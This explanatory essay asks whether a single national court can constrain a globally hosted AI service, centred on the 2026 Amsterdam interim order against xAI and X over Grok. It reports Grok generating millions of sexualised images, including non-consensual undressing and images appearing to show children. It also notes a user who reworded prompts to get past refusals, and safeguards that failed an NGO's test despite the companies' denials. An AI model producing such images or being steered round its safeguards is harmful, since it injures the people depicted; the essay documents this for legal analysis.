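# Can a single national court constrain a globally deployed AI system?

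## Where an AI service can be reached by a court

A small number of companies offer AI models to users all over the world, but a national court's officials can enforce its orders only within their own country. Can one such court make a provider (the company that controls an AI model and offers it to users) end a dangerous behaviour of its model in time? The answer depends partly on law and partly on where the company keeps its people, machines and money. Judges have faced versions of this problem before, with search engines and social platforms. AI has added a new class of case, and the leading example so far is the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) against the companies behind the chatbot Grok, over sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

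### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training takes a great deal of computing power, usually in a few large data centres, but it produces a set of files that are easy to move. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that a model can cross borders trivially, while the legality of training or offering it differs between countries. For instance, if a developer broke European data protection law by training on Europeans' personal data, it is far from clear what a European regulator should do about someone who later adapts the finished model for a local purpose.

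Most of the strongest models run on servers that the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can change or withdraw these models at any time. Users seldom know where the server is, and the provider may not have chosen it in advance. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, says that by default a request may run "in any available geography". For most current models, customers can pay 10% more to keep requests in the United States. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where business customers can have their data stored. In only three of them (Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates) can customers also choose to have the model run there, and even then some of the processing may happen elsewhere. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models.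 According to its *Regional availability by models*, it can process a request in one region, within one broader geography, or at any supported site in the world.

The servers are spread very unevenly across countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of cloud computing chips that sorts countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity, where a court has an AI service's users within its territory but not its servers.

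Other businesses often stand between the model and the user. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it and the person who types the request are generally three different parties. A bank or a software firm may build a hosted model into a product under its own name, and OpenAI alone reports over a million business customers in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. Phone users get their apps through Apple's or Google's store. xAI, in California, trains and maintains Grok, but people use it through iOS and Android apps, a website and the social platform X, which a Dublin company operates in Europe.

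Some developers publish their model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot turn off the copies.

### What a court finds on its own territory

Each of these routes leaves somebody or something in the users' country, though how useful that is to a court varies a good deal.

| Route to the user | What a local court may find at home | What remains out of its hands |
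|---|---|---|
| Provider's own website or app | Users, and perhaps a subsidiary with staff and a bank account | The model, and the engineers who can change it |
| App store | The store's local company, which can remove the app | The provider's website |
| Business customer | A local firm that has built the model into its product | The same model inside other firms' products |
| Social platform | The platform's local company and its advertisers | The provider's separate app and website |
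| Data centre | Machines, and the company that operates them | Requests that the provider sends to another site |
| Downloadable weights | People who run copies, and local sites that offer them | Every copy abroad |

A local subsidiary looks like the most promising of these, but providers do not have one everywhere. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, individual users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with an Irish company, while British users contract with a Delaware company whose office is in San Francisco. A subsidiary may also be the wrong target, because the company that signs the contracts and collects the subscriptions may not be the one whose engineers can retrain the model, and an order against one does not automatically bind the other.

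A data centre in a court's territory gives the court less power over an AI service than the size of the data centre suggests. Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them by number but 48 percent by investment value, which they used as a proxy for computing capacity. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of the value. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value. The country where a data centre stands, the operator's home country and the country whose residents' data it holds can all claim authority over it. Richardson and colleagues warn that such a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation. If a court closed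 one data centre, a provider that can route requests to any available site would probably lose some speed and little else.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different powers, and a court that has one may lack another. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) describes these powers as they appear in the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential American summary of foreign relations law, and explains that the distinction matters because different rules govern each.

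Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to given people, property or conduct. States use this power broadly. California's AI laws, for example, apply based on where users are, regardless of where the company is. One of them, SB 942, covers AI systems that have over a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California, so a provider in London or Tokyo has to comply just as one in Silicon Valley does (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). International law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but Ryngaert complains that nobody has said how strong a territorial connection must be. His example is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that it clears through an American bank account. An AI request whose only link to a country is the server it runs on raises much the same doubt.

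Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to hear a case against a particular defendant. In its European terms, OpenAI agrees in advance that consumers may sue it in their local courts under local law. Businesses must bring their claims in the courts of San Francisco under California law. Someone who is harmed by the model but has never used it has accepted neither set of terms, so the court's own rules must give it jurisdiction over the foreign company. The *Restatement* holds that customary international law sets no limit on jurisdiction to adjudicate. Ryngaert thinks it may, but in practice the limits come mostly from each country's own law.

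Jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel obedience, is by far the narrowest kind. A court might have its officials seize the fees that local businesses owe an AI provider, but it cannot send them into the provider's headquarters abroad. The classic authority is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927). A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer after he landed in Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, found nothing unlawful in a state trying someone at home for acts outside its territory. But it also held that, without a rule that permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state".

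### What an interim injunction is

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, says judges use injunctions mostly when money could not compensate for the harm, as when a developer is about to tear down a historic landmark. A judge can grant an interim injunction before finally deciding the case. Courts also call this a preliminary, temporary or interlocutory injunction, and some legal systems have more than one kind. In the United States, a judge can issue a temporary order very quickly, if necessary without hearing the other side, while a preliminary injunction follows notice and a hearing and lasts while the case is pending.

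An interim injunction is a temporary order that a court makes before it has examined the evidence in full and reached a final judgment. The judge works from a provisional view of the facts and may lift the order later if that view turns out to be mistaken. Common-law courts therefore usually require the applicant to post a bond or promise compensation in case the order proves unjustified; in many civil-law countries the judge can choose whether to ask for security. Against a provider with millions of paying customers, the security could be more than a charity or an injured individual can afford. The advantage of an interim injunction is speed, since a lawsuit that runs for two or three years may well end in a judgment about a model that nobody offers any more. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by November 2026 its documentation already listed the model as deprecated,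 meaning it was due to be retired.

Damages, the ordinary remedy in a civil case, compensate the victim after the harm is done. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Injunction*, many applicants would rather prevent the act than receive money for it. That preference makes sense for some AI harms, since nobody can collect every copy of a fake sexual image or undo the theft of a hospital's records. A rich defendant can also treat damages as a running cost and carry on, whereas an injunction, at least formally, requires it to stop.

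A regulator acts under a particular statute, chooses its own cases and can use investigative powers that private claimants lack, but a victim usually cannot make it act, or act soon. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the Dutch organisation behind the Grok case went to court because it had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly. But a court's decision is narrower than a regulator's. The court answers only the request before it, and, as the Federal Judicial Center notes, an injunction traditionally binds only the parties to the case and usually only within the court's own territory.

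### The chain an order must complete

Suppose a hosted model starts helping people break into hospital networks, and a group of hospitals in a country with no AI data centres asks its local court for an interim injunction. For the injunction to work, six conditions must be met.

1. The court needs power over the defendant, and over a defendant that can do something about the model. If the hospitals sue only a local sales office, they may win an order against people who have no access to the weights.
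2. The hospitals must show grounds for urgency. They will have to do so largely from the outside, with their own tests and records of attacks, because the provider holds the usage logs.
3. The judge must settle the order's territorial scope. This is awkward in the hospitals' case, since the attackers may well be abroad. An order that covers only users inside the country would leave a foreign attacker free to go on using the model against the same hospitals.
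4. There has to be a change that the provider can make. It might strengthen its safeguards (the training, filters and account rules meant to stop prohibited output or actions), switch off one function, refuse users who appear to be in the country, which engineers call geoblocking, or withdraw the model. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. That readiness holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user is of low or middling skill.
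5. Disobedience must carry a sanction that hurts. In civil-law countries this is typically a daily penalty, a sum fixed in advance for each day of disobedience; in common-law countries it is contempt of court, which can mean a fine, the seizure of assets or prison. A sum that would ruin a small firm may be trivial to a large AI company.
6. Somebody has to be able to enforce the sanction, either against money, staff or business partners inside the country or by persuading a court abroad to give effect to the order.

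If the provider obeys the court, the last two steps are unnecessary, and a provider with customers and a reputation to protect in the country has good reason to obey. But the hospitals cannot count on this, and each step takes time while the attacks continue.

### A border for the court and none for the model

The third and sixth steps are in tension. A court's power to compel ends at the border, but a single change to a hosted model can take effect everywhere at once. In the Grok dispute, the companies' own lawyers wrote that xAI had introduced its new restrictions on images of real people "globally, including in the Netherlands". If a provider responds to a local order with a global change, one judge has in effect protected users in countries whose courts nobody asked to rule. The judge may also have imposed one country's law on places where the output was legal, and foreign governments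 and courts may object.

A provider under a local order can change what it offers in one country and leave everything else alone. Companies already vary their services by region. When a business customer ties ChatGPT to servers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, OpenAI offers it only two models and no image generation. A local change may be enough for a claimant if the harm happens where the user is. It would be almost no use to the hospitals, which would need the provider to act worldwide. A court in the provider's own country is best placed to compel that, because the engineers and most of the assets are likely to be there. Plaintiffs in the United States have begun to ask such courts for much more than a change to one model. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits sued five AI companies in November 2026 to freeze the development of the most advanced models.

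## The Amsterdam order against Grok

The Dutch foundation Offlimits sued in Amsterdam, where it has an office, rather than in the developer's home courts. It summoned three companies from California, Texas and Ireland. Offlimits began in 1995 as a hotline for reports of child abuse images. It now also runs a helpline, and in 2025 it received hundreds of reports about sexual images made or edited with AI.

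Offlimits asked for much less than the plaintiffs in the American suits. In its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), its lawyers asked that Grok stop undressing real people without their consent and stop producing sexual images of children. They did not ask for damages or for the companies to remove existing images worldwide. They wrote that they had limited the claims "so that they can be easily granted".

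The Amsterdam District Court published its judgment in Dutch (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026), and the Dutch text is authoritative. The English version on Offlimits' website appears to be a machine translation. It turns "sufficient ground" into "sufficient funds" and calls Grok an online community where the Dutch has "large language model". The judge wrote that the companies will owe no penalty *if* they really make the images impossible, but the English version has "as" instead of "if", which wrongly suggests the judge believed they had already done so.

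### From launch to judgment

At the end of December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures on the platform by asking Grok. The following sequence comes from the judgment, which relies on the companies' own account for the safeguards of 4 and 20 January.

| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 0 | Elon Musk announces the editing feature |
| 4 January 2026 | 6 | xAI tightens its filters against sexual images of children |
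| 9 January | 11 | The companies restrict image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | 16 | X announces a block on putting real people into revealing clothes through Grok's X account |
| 20 January | 22 | xAI strengthens its safeguards for images of real people |
| 4 February | 37 | Offlimits sends a demand letter |
| 19 February | 52 | Offlimits applies for an urgent hearing, and the court sets a date the same day |
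| 24 February | 57 | A bailiff serves the summonses |
| 6 March | 67 | The companies' lawyers deny that Grok can still make such images |
| 9 March | 70 | The two sides meet, and Offlimits then runs new tests |
| 12 March | 73 | The judge hears the case |
| 26 March | 87 | The judge gives judgment |

The court took 35 of those 87 days. Before that, Offlimits took 37 days to send its letter and another 15 to apply for a hearing. Offlimits told the judge that its ordinary lawsuit against a Dutch porn site, in which it also sought only an injunction, lasted more than two years.

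Offlimits sent its letter by post, by email and to the lawyers who usually act for X in the Netherlands. One of those lawyers replied on 9 February that he would not act in this case and that X wanted the letter sent directly to the companies by post. Offlimits pointed out that this reply showed X knew about the letter. The companies did not reply on the substance until six days before the hearing.

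To summon the two American companies, the bailiff left copies of the summons with the public prosecutor's office in Amsterdam, to be sent abroad under a 1965 treaty. For the Irish company, he used the EU's official channel. Copies also went out by courier, registered letter and email. All three companies sent lawyers to the hearing, so the judge did not have to decide whether the papers had arrived.

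### The estimate of three million images

The best-known figure in the case is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated that Grok posted 3,002,712 sexualised images on X in the first 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January, and that 23,338 of them appear to show children. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in that period, and CCDH sorted a sample of 20,000 with the help of AI. According to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children.

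CCDH's figures are approximate. The figure for children rests on only 101 cases in the sample, so chance alone could easily make it a fifth too high or too low. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the prompts, and had not determined whether anyone consented. Its three million is therefore a count of sexualised pictures, and the number of people Grok undressed against their will could be much lower. A more cautious review by The New York Times (2026) put sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, at least 41 percent of the posts it examined. The two results are compatible because the newspaper counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children.

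In its summons, Offlimits described the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. CCDH had said only that they appeared to depict children, and the judge quoted CCDH's wording. Offlimits had no count of victims in the Netherlands but argued that, with so many images, there must be many. Victims seldom know which tool someone used on their photograph.

None of this decided the case, because the judge had to assess what Grok could do in March. But the estimate shows how much had happened before any court could act. The 11 days ended 77 days before the judgment. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that pictures from removed posts often remained available to anyone with the direct link. Offlimits asked the judge only to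 stop new images.

### The denial and the test

The companies told the judge that, like Offlimits, they opposed such images, that their terms of use prohibited them, and that their safeguards now worked. The parties disagreed about the safeguards and about whether the companies would keep their word without the threat of a penalty.

The lawyers wrote in the letter of 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. At the meeting on 9 March, Offlimits replied that its tests had shown otherwise, but gave no details. The lawyers asked the same day for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Two days later, the day before the hearing, Offlimits sent examples from new tests it had run after the meeting.

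The main exhibit was a video Grok made after Offlimits gave it a photograph of a real man and asked for footage of him slowly undressing. The companies did not dispute that Grok had never checked whether the man agreed, and they accepted that the process used his personal data. The judge therefore found it plausible that Grok still helped people make undressing images without consent.

The judge found the companies' own explanation doubtful even without the video. The companies said that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also that a guarantee of 100 percent compliance was technically impossible. Their account of the January safeguards covered Grok on X and the website grok.com but, for no obvious reason, left out the separate phone app. They had rerun Offlimits' prompts, and the version of Grok inside X had rejected them. The judge thought this was not enough, partly because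 the companies admitted that they had never tested prompts containing a child's age, which they said the law forbade. That may be a fair excuse, but without those tests they had little basis for saying that Grok could not produce such images.

The evidence on children was weaker. Offlimits submitted images of an invented girl whom it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised, though without explicit nudity, and the judge did not decide whether it was illegal. The judge found it enough that users could probe the limits and that doubts remained about the safeguards.

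Paragraph 4.17 of the judgment contains one factual slip that others have repeated. The judge wrote that Offlimits made the video on the same day as the categorical denial, but the denial is in the letter of 6 March and the video dates from 9 March. Jahangir reported the same-day version, and PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) even says the denial arrived that morning. The three days matter little, since the companies stood by their denial at the hearing.

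A few test results cannot show how often the safeguards failed. The judge did not record whether the video came from the app, the website or X, so Grok on X may have rejected the prompt every time while the app did not. But Offlimits did not have to measure a failure rate. The judge asked whether the companies had shown in sufficiently concrete terms that their measures worked, decided that justified doubt remained, and treated that doubt as enough to make the case urgent. The uncertainty therefore counted against xAI, which can test its own model far more thoroughly than any outsider.

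### Users, tools and liability

The judge held that digitally undressing a real person without consent violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Sexual images of children needed another legal ground, because a picture of an invented child may not contain anyone's personal data. For these images, the judge relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful acts, and held that helping users make them breaches an unwritten duty of proper conduct.

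xAI's best argument was that the user makes the image and merely employs Grok as an instrument. The judge did not need to decide whether that was right. A court can prohibit something without first settling who is liable for it, and xAI controls what Grok can do, which makes it the appropriate party to prevent the images. This was a useful shortcut for Offlimits. Arguments over whether the user or the developer should pay for an AI system's output could occupy a court for years, and the judge could stop the output without them.

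The companies also tried to have the case thrown out, arguing that Offlimits had not consulted them properly before suing. The judge pointed to the unanswered February letter. Under Dutch rules for public-interest claims, Offlimits could represent future victims without naming any of them.

X Corp and the Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), offered almost no separate defence. They did not argue that X did more to stop the spread of these images than Grok did to stop their creation. Users could move between Grok and X with a click, so the judge concluded that the doubts about Grok also applied to X.

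### A separate basis for each company

Before any of this the judge had to establish jurisdiction to adjudicate, and did so separately for each company and each kind of image.

| Company | Undressing of real people | Sexual images of children |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, California | GDPR, Article 79(2) | Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, Article 7 |
| XIUC, Dublin | GDPR, Article 79(2) | Brussels I bis Regulation, Article 7(2) |
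| X Corp, Texas | Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, Article 7 | The same article, but with the limit in paragraph 4.24 |

Article 79(2) of the GDPR lets people sue a "controller", the party that decides why and how to use their personal data, in the EU country where they live. xAI and XIUC had each named themselves as controller in their European privacy policies, so Offlimits could sue them in Amsterdam under this provision. The judge treated Offlimits as the person whose data was at stake. This is a little odd because Offlimits is a foundation, not an individual, but the summons cites earlier Dutch rulings that let interest groups rely on the same provision.

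For the claims about images of children, the judge had jurisdiction over the Irish company under the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's courts hear a civil case, because the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands. For the remaining claims against the American companies, the judge relied on a Dutch rule that lets a court with jurisdiction over one defendant also hear claims against others if the claims are so closely related that it makes sense to hear them together. The claims met this test because Offlimits had made the same claims on the same grounds against all three companies. The judge applied Dutch law to the wrongful-act claims because both sides had assumed in their arguments that it applied.

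X Corp was the most remote of the three because it offers no service in the Netherlands, where XIUC operates the platform. The judge limited the order against X Corp for that reason in paragraph 4.24. If X Corp helps to spread an undressing image of a Dutch resident in, say, Texas, the damage still occurs in the Netherlands, where the victim lives. But an image of an invented child depicts no one who lives in the Netherlands, so the judge held that a Dutch court has no international jurisdiction over the spread of such images outside the country and cannot rule on whether it is lawful there. The judge did not limit the order against XIUC in this way.

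This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4.7, where the judge accepted jurisdiction over X Corp for both kinds of image. Perhaps the judge meant that the connection between the claims was enough to give the court jurisdiction over X Corp, but not to extend a Dutch prohibition to conduct with no Dutch victim or audience. The judgment contains no explanation. Either way, the order against X Corp is narrower than the one Offlimits requested.

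### The orders and the penalty

| Company | What the judge prohibited |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images with a function that partly or wholly undresses people without their explicit consent, where those people live in the Netherlands |
| xAI | Making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing, in the Netherlands, images from Grok that count as child pornography under Dutch law |
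| X Corp | Offering Grok as part of X while xAI breaches the first prohibition |
| XIUC | Offering Grok as part of X while xAI breaches either prohibition |

Each company must also confirm in writing to Offlimits that it has complied, and explain how. A company that breaks its prohibition or fails to send this confirmation owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million per company. Offlimits had asked for the same daily amount with no maximum.

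The judge justified the penalty mainly by the companies' behaviour. They had given users wide freedom to make and share these images, acted only after a public outcry, ignored the February letter and then denied everything with a certainty that their own statements undermined. The judge added that the companies would pay nothing if they did what they claimed to be doing.

Offlimits could enforce the judgment at once, without waiting for an appeal or providing security. The official costs of the case were also low, at €2,226.57 including a court fee of €735, and the judge ordered the companies to pay them.

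The orders are less carefully drafted than the reasoning. They set no deadline for the compliance letters, although Offlimits had asked for them within ten working days of service and Jahangir reported that deadline as part of the ruling. Two cross-references are also wrong. The order that X Corp report on its compliance refers to the paragraph on xAI's penalty, and the matching order for XIUC refers to X Corp's letter. The judge's meaning is clear, but a company disputing a penalty for a late or missing letter could raise these flaws.

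### A Dutch order with effects abroad

The day after the judgment, Offlimits (2026) announced that the ruling "applies worldwide" and that the judge had granted all its claims. Neither statement matches the judgment. The judge narrowed the claim against X Corp, limited the penalty and dismissed the rest of what Offlimits had asked for. The word "worldwide" does not appear in the orders. The court's summary describes a ban on images of people who live in the Netherlands and on making and distributing images in the Netherlands.

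Offlimits had asked for a ban on undressing people without consent, "in any event" where they lived in the Netherlands. This wording left room for a ban that also protected people living elsewhere. The judge dropped the words "in any event", so the ban applies only to people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits had itself argued, to establish jurisdiction, that its claims related exclusively to the Netherlands.

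But the first prohibition may well force a worldwide change. It covers images of people who live in the Netherlands, and the judge set no condition on where the user or the server is. If a user in Brazil has Grok undress a Utrecht resident without her consent, xAI breaches the prohibition just as it would if her neighbour had done it. According to the summons, Grok and X keep no record of where the people in these images live, and a photograph rarely shows this. xAI therefore cannot reliably identify Dutch residents, and the only safe way to protect them is to stop Grok from undressing anyone without proof of consent.

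Offlimits' lawyer Karlijn Han told Jahangir that the companies must stop offering a function that can undress Dutch people, and so must stop offering it everywhere. In *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026), Offlimits argues more carefully that X will *effectively* have to disable the function worldwide. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes the protected group as people living in the Netherlands and makes no claim about the rest of the world.

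How far the order's effect extends in practice depends on xAI. The company could build a check for consent, since the judge did not prohibit images that people have explicitly agreed to. It could also switch the function off only for users in the Netherlands and hope that nobody proves that a user abroad made an undressed image of a Dutch resident. Each such image would breach the order, but Offlimits would first have to find it, identify the person in it and show that it came from Grok.

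xAI's earlier restrictions had already mixed global and local measures. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced in January that Grok's X account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing in any country, but that it would block the generation of new images of real people in such clothing only where they were illegal. The second measure depends on the law of a place. If a user somewhere with no such law asks for a nude picture of a Dutch resident, a block of that kind does not help the person in the picture, and the Amsterdam order does.

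The second prohibition, on sexual images of children, covers only what xAI does in the Netherlands. A block that reliably kept these images from Dutch users would therefore probably satisfy most of it.

### What followed

The companies said little in public. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions to the company. X did not respond to Jahangir before publication.

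No appeal, compliance letter, repeat test or penalty payment has since been reported in Dutch or English sources. Some may have gone unreported, because Offlimits did not have to publish any compliance letters it received, and a company can pay a penalty without telling anyone. An appeal would be harder to miss by now. Meta appealed against another urgent Amsterdam order, which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had won on 2 October 2025, and the appeal court, Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026), ruled on 10 March 2026. On the same timetable, an appeal in the Grok case would have ended around the start of September. It therefore remains unknown whether the order changed Grok's behaviour or only added a penalty to safeguards that xAI had introduced, or said it had introduced, two months before.

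In July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man it accused of making sexual deepfakes of adults and children. The suit rests on the same view xAI had put to the Amsterdam judge, that the user is to blame. It was xAI's first suit of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt* reports that, according to xAI, the man used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 and reworded his requests when Grok rejected them. By xAI's account, he was still trying four weeks after the safeguards of 20 January, though the report does not make clear which attempts succeeded.

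Later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The Amsterdam judge had protected only residents of the Netherlands, so someone who lives in Britain has to go to another court. Asato's case does not prove that Grok went on making such images after March.

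xAI was meanwhile fighting a law in Minnesota, the first in the United States to ban fake AI nudes. In September it failed to have the ban struck down, though its constitutional challenge continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). The EU's own ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes. By then the Amsterdam judgment was more than eight months old.

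## How a court gains power over a foreign provider

The Amsterdam judge needed three different jurisdictional rules to hear Offlimits' claims against three companies. A court without jurisdiction to adjudicate must dismiss the case, however dangerous the model is. Resolving a dispute over jurisdiction can also take a long time. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 and did not learn until November 2025 that they could sue there.

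### The European routes

In the EU, a claimant's choice of court depends mostly on where the defendant has its seat.

| Rule | Companies covered | Where the claimant can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels I bis, Article 4 | Companies based in the EU | The company's home country |
| Brussels I bis, Article 7(2) | Companies based in the EU | Where the harm began or where the damage occurs |
| GDPR, Article 79(2) | Any company whose use of the data falls under the GDPR | The claimant's home country, or one where the company has an establishment |
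| National law | Companies based outside the EU | Varies by country |
| Brussels I bis, Article 35 | Mainly companies that a claimant must sue elsewhere on the substance | A country with a real link to the measure, for interim orders only |

Article 7(2) covers wrongful acts and gives jurisdiction to the courts of the place "where the harmful event occurred or may occur". The EU's Court of Justice read this rule broadly in 1976, in a case about a French potash mine that discharged salt into the Rhine. A Dutch nursery downstream used the river water on its plants. The Court held that the nursery could sue in France, where the pollution began, or in the Netherlands, where it did the damage. On the same reasoning, a hospital could sue a provider's Irish subsidiary in the hospital's own country if someone used the model to break into its network. The words "or may occur" mean the hospital could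 sue before an attack took place. But the article does not cover the subsidiary's parent in California.

Article 79(2) of the GDPR, which Offlimits used against xAI, covers the parent company even if it has no office in the EU. The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and the claimant need not be a customer. This makes the article well suited to victims of fake sexual images, who have often never used the tool. It would help the hospital much less, because the hospital's complaint is about a break-in, not about how the provider handled personal data.

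### Claims to remove online content

Online harm can occur in every EU country at once, which would give a claimant 27 possible places to sue. The Court of Justice limited that choice in *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017). A Swedish trade association had put an Estonian company on an online blacklist and accused it of fraud, and readers had added about a thousand comments. The company and one of its employees sued in Estonia to have the entry corrected and the comments removed, and to recover damages.

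Under earlier case law, the victim of a defamatory publication could sue in each country where it circulated, for the damage done in that country. The Court refused to extend this rule to requests for correction and removal. Because a website is accessible everywhere, a request to change it is "single and indivisible", and only a court that can hear the whole damages claim may grant it. Such a court must be in the publisher's home country or in the country where the victim has its "centre of interests", which for a company is where it does most of its business. The Estonian company did most of its business in Sweden, so it may well have had to sue there.

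The Court confirmed in *Gtflix Tv* (2021) that a claimant can still seek damages country by country. A court may therefore have the power to award damages for local harm but not to order the removal of what caused it.

It is unclear how far this limit applies to AI models. Everyone sees the same web page, but a model produces each output on request, and a provider can treat users in different countries differently. A claim to stop certain outputs for users in one country is therefore divisible, unlike the Estonian company's claim. A claim that the provider should retrain the model looks more like a request to change a website, since one set of weights may serve every country.

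Even if the limit does apply, it would do little harm to an individual victim, whose centre of interests is usually at home. Campaign groups would face more difficulty, because the Court held in another 2021 case that claimants cannot rely on their centre of interests unless the content identifies them, directly or indirectly. A group that sues to prevent images of future victims could not easily meet that requirement.

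### Interim orders from a court that cannot decide the case

Article 35 of the Brussels I bis Regulation lets a claimant ask one country's court for an interim measure even if another country's courts have jurisdiction over the main dispute. This could help someone who needs a quick order at home but must bring the main case in Dublin.

The leading case, *Van Uden* (1998), arose from the same urgent Dutch procedure that Offlimits later used. Van Uden, a Dutch shipping company, had to take its dispute with the German company Deco-Line to arbitration. In the meantime, it asked a Rotterdam judge to make Deco-Line pay part of the disputed debt. The Court of Justice held that a judge can rely on what is now Article 35 only if there is a "real connecting link" between the subject matter of the measure and the court's territory. A judge can order an advance payment under that article only if the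 claimant guarantees repayment in case it loses, and if the order is limited to specific assets that are in the territory or due to arrive there.

The measure itself must be linked to the court's territory, and harm to a local victim may not be enough. An order to stop serving local users, or to freeze fees in a local bank account, has an obvious link, but an order that engineers in California retrain a model has a weak one. The Regulation also confines measures of this kind to the country of the court that grants them, so the claimant cannot have the order enforced in Ireland, for example. A court with jurisdiction over the substance faces neither restriction, as the Court made clear in *Van Uden*. A claimant who wants the model itself changed therefore has good reason to find such a court at the start, as Offlimits did.

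### A real and substantial connection

Canadian courts ask whether there is a "real and substantial connection" with the province where the claimant sues. In a dispute over a water taxi in Venice, the Supreme Court of Canada applied this as a two-stage test, according to the law firm Torys (2025). The claimant must first show a recognised connection, such as the defendant doing business in the province or a contract made there that bears on the dispute. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak.

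The Sinclair family, who brought the case, had arranged the taxi through American Express, with which they had a contract made in Ontario. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this contract did not give Ontario's courts power over the Italian companies. Staley, Woodin and colleagues (2025), in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*, conclude that someone who sues several foreign defendants must now show a connection with each. AI companies often consist of many legal entities, so this requirement could become a serious obstacle.

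The publishers who sued OpenAI, including the Toronto Star, had to pass this test three months later. They alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles to train its models and broken their websites' terms of use. On 7 November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court held that the court could hear these claims. Wolanski and Taillieu report in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use* that the ruling covers six of the OpenAI companies the publishers sued.

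An Ontario court could take jurisdiction over OpenAI even without an OpenAI office in the province. According to Mondaq's *Canadian Media vs. OpenAI*, the judge relied on allegations that OpenAI had collected data from Canadian websites, and had made contracts and offered its products in Ontario. JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem* adds that the articles came from Canada and earned money there, and that Canadian law governed the websites' terms. OpenAI could still have had the case moved by showing that the United States was clearly the more appropriate place for it, but it did not persuade the judge.

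Most of these connections would exist in almost any rich country where OpenAI sells ChatGPT. The claim about the websites' terms applies mainly to publishers. A hospital or the victim of a fake image has no contract with the provider and would have to rely on the provider's local business and the harm.

### Online services in American courts

American law divides jurisdiction over a defendant into two types. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a company, including one about events on another continent. Since *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), normally only courts in the states where a company is incorporated or headquartered have had general jurisdiction over it. A foreigner can therefore sue a California AI company in California, but an American can seldom use general jurisdiction to sue a provider based in London or Beijing.

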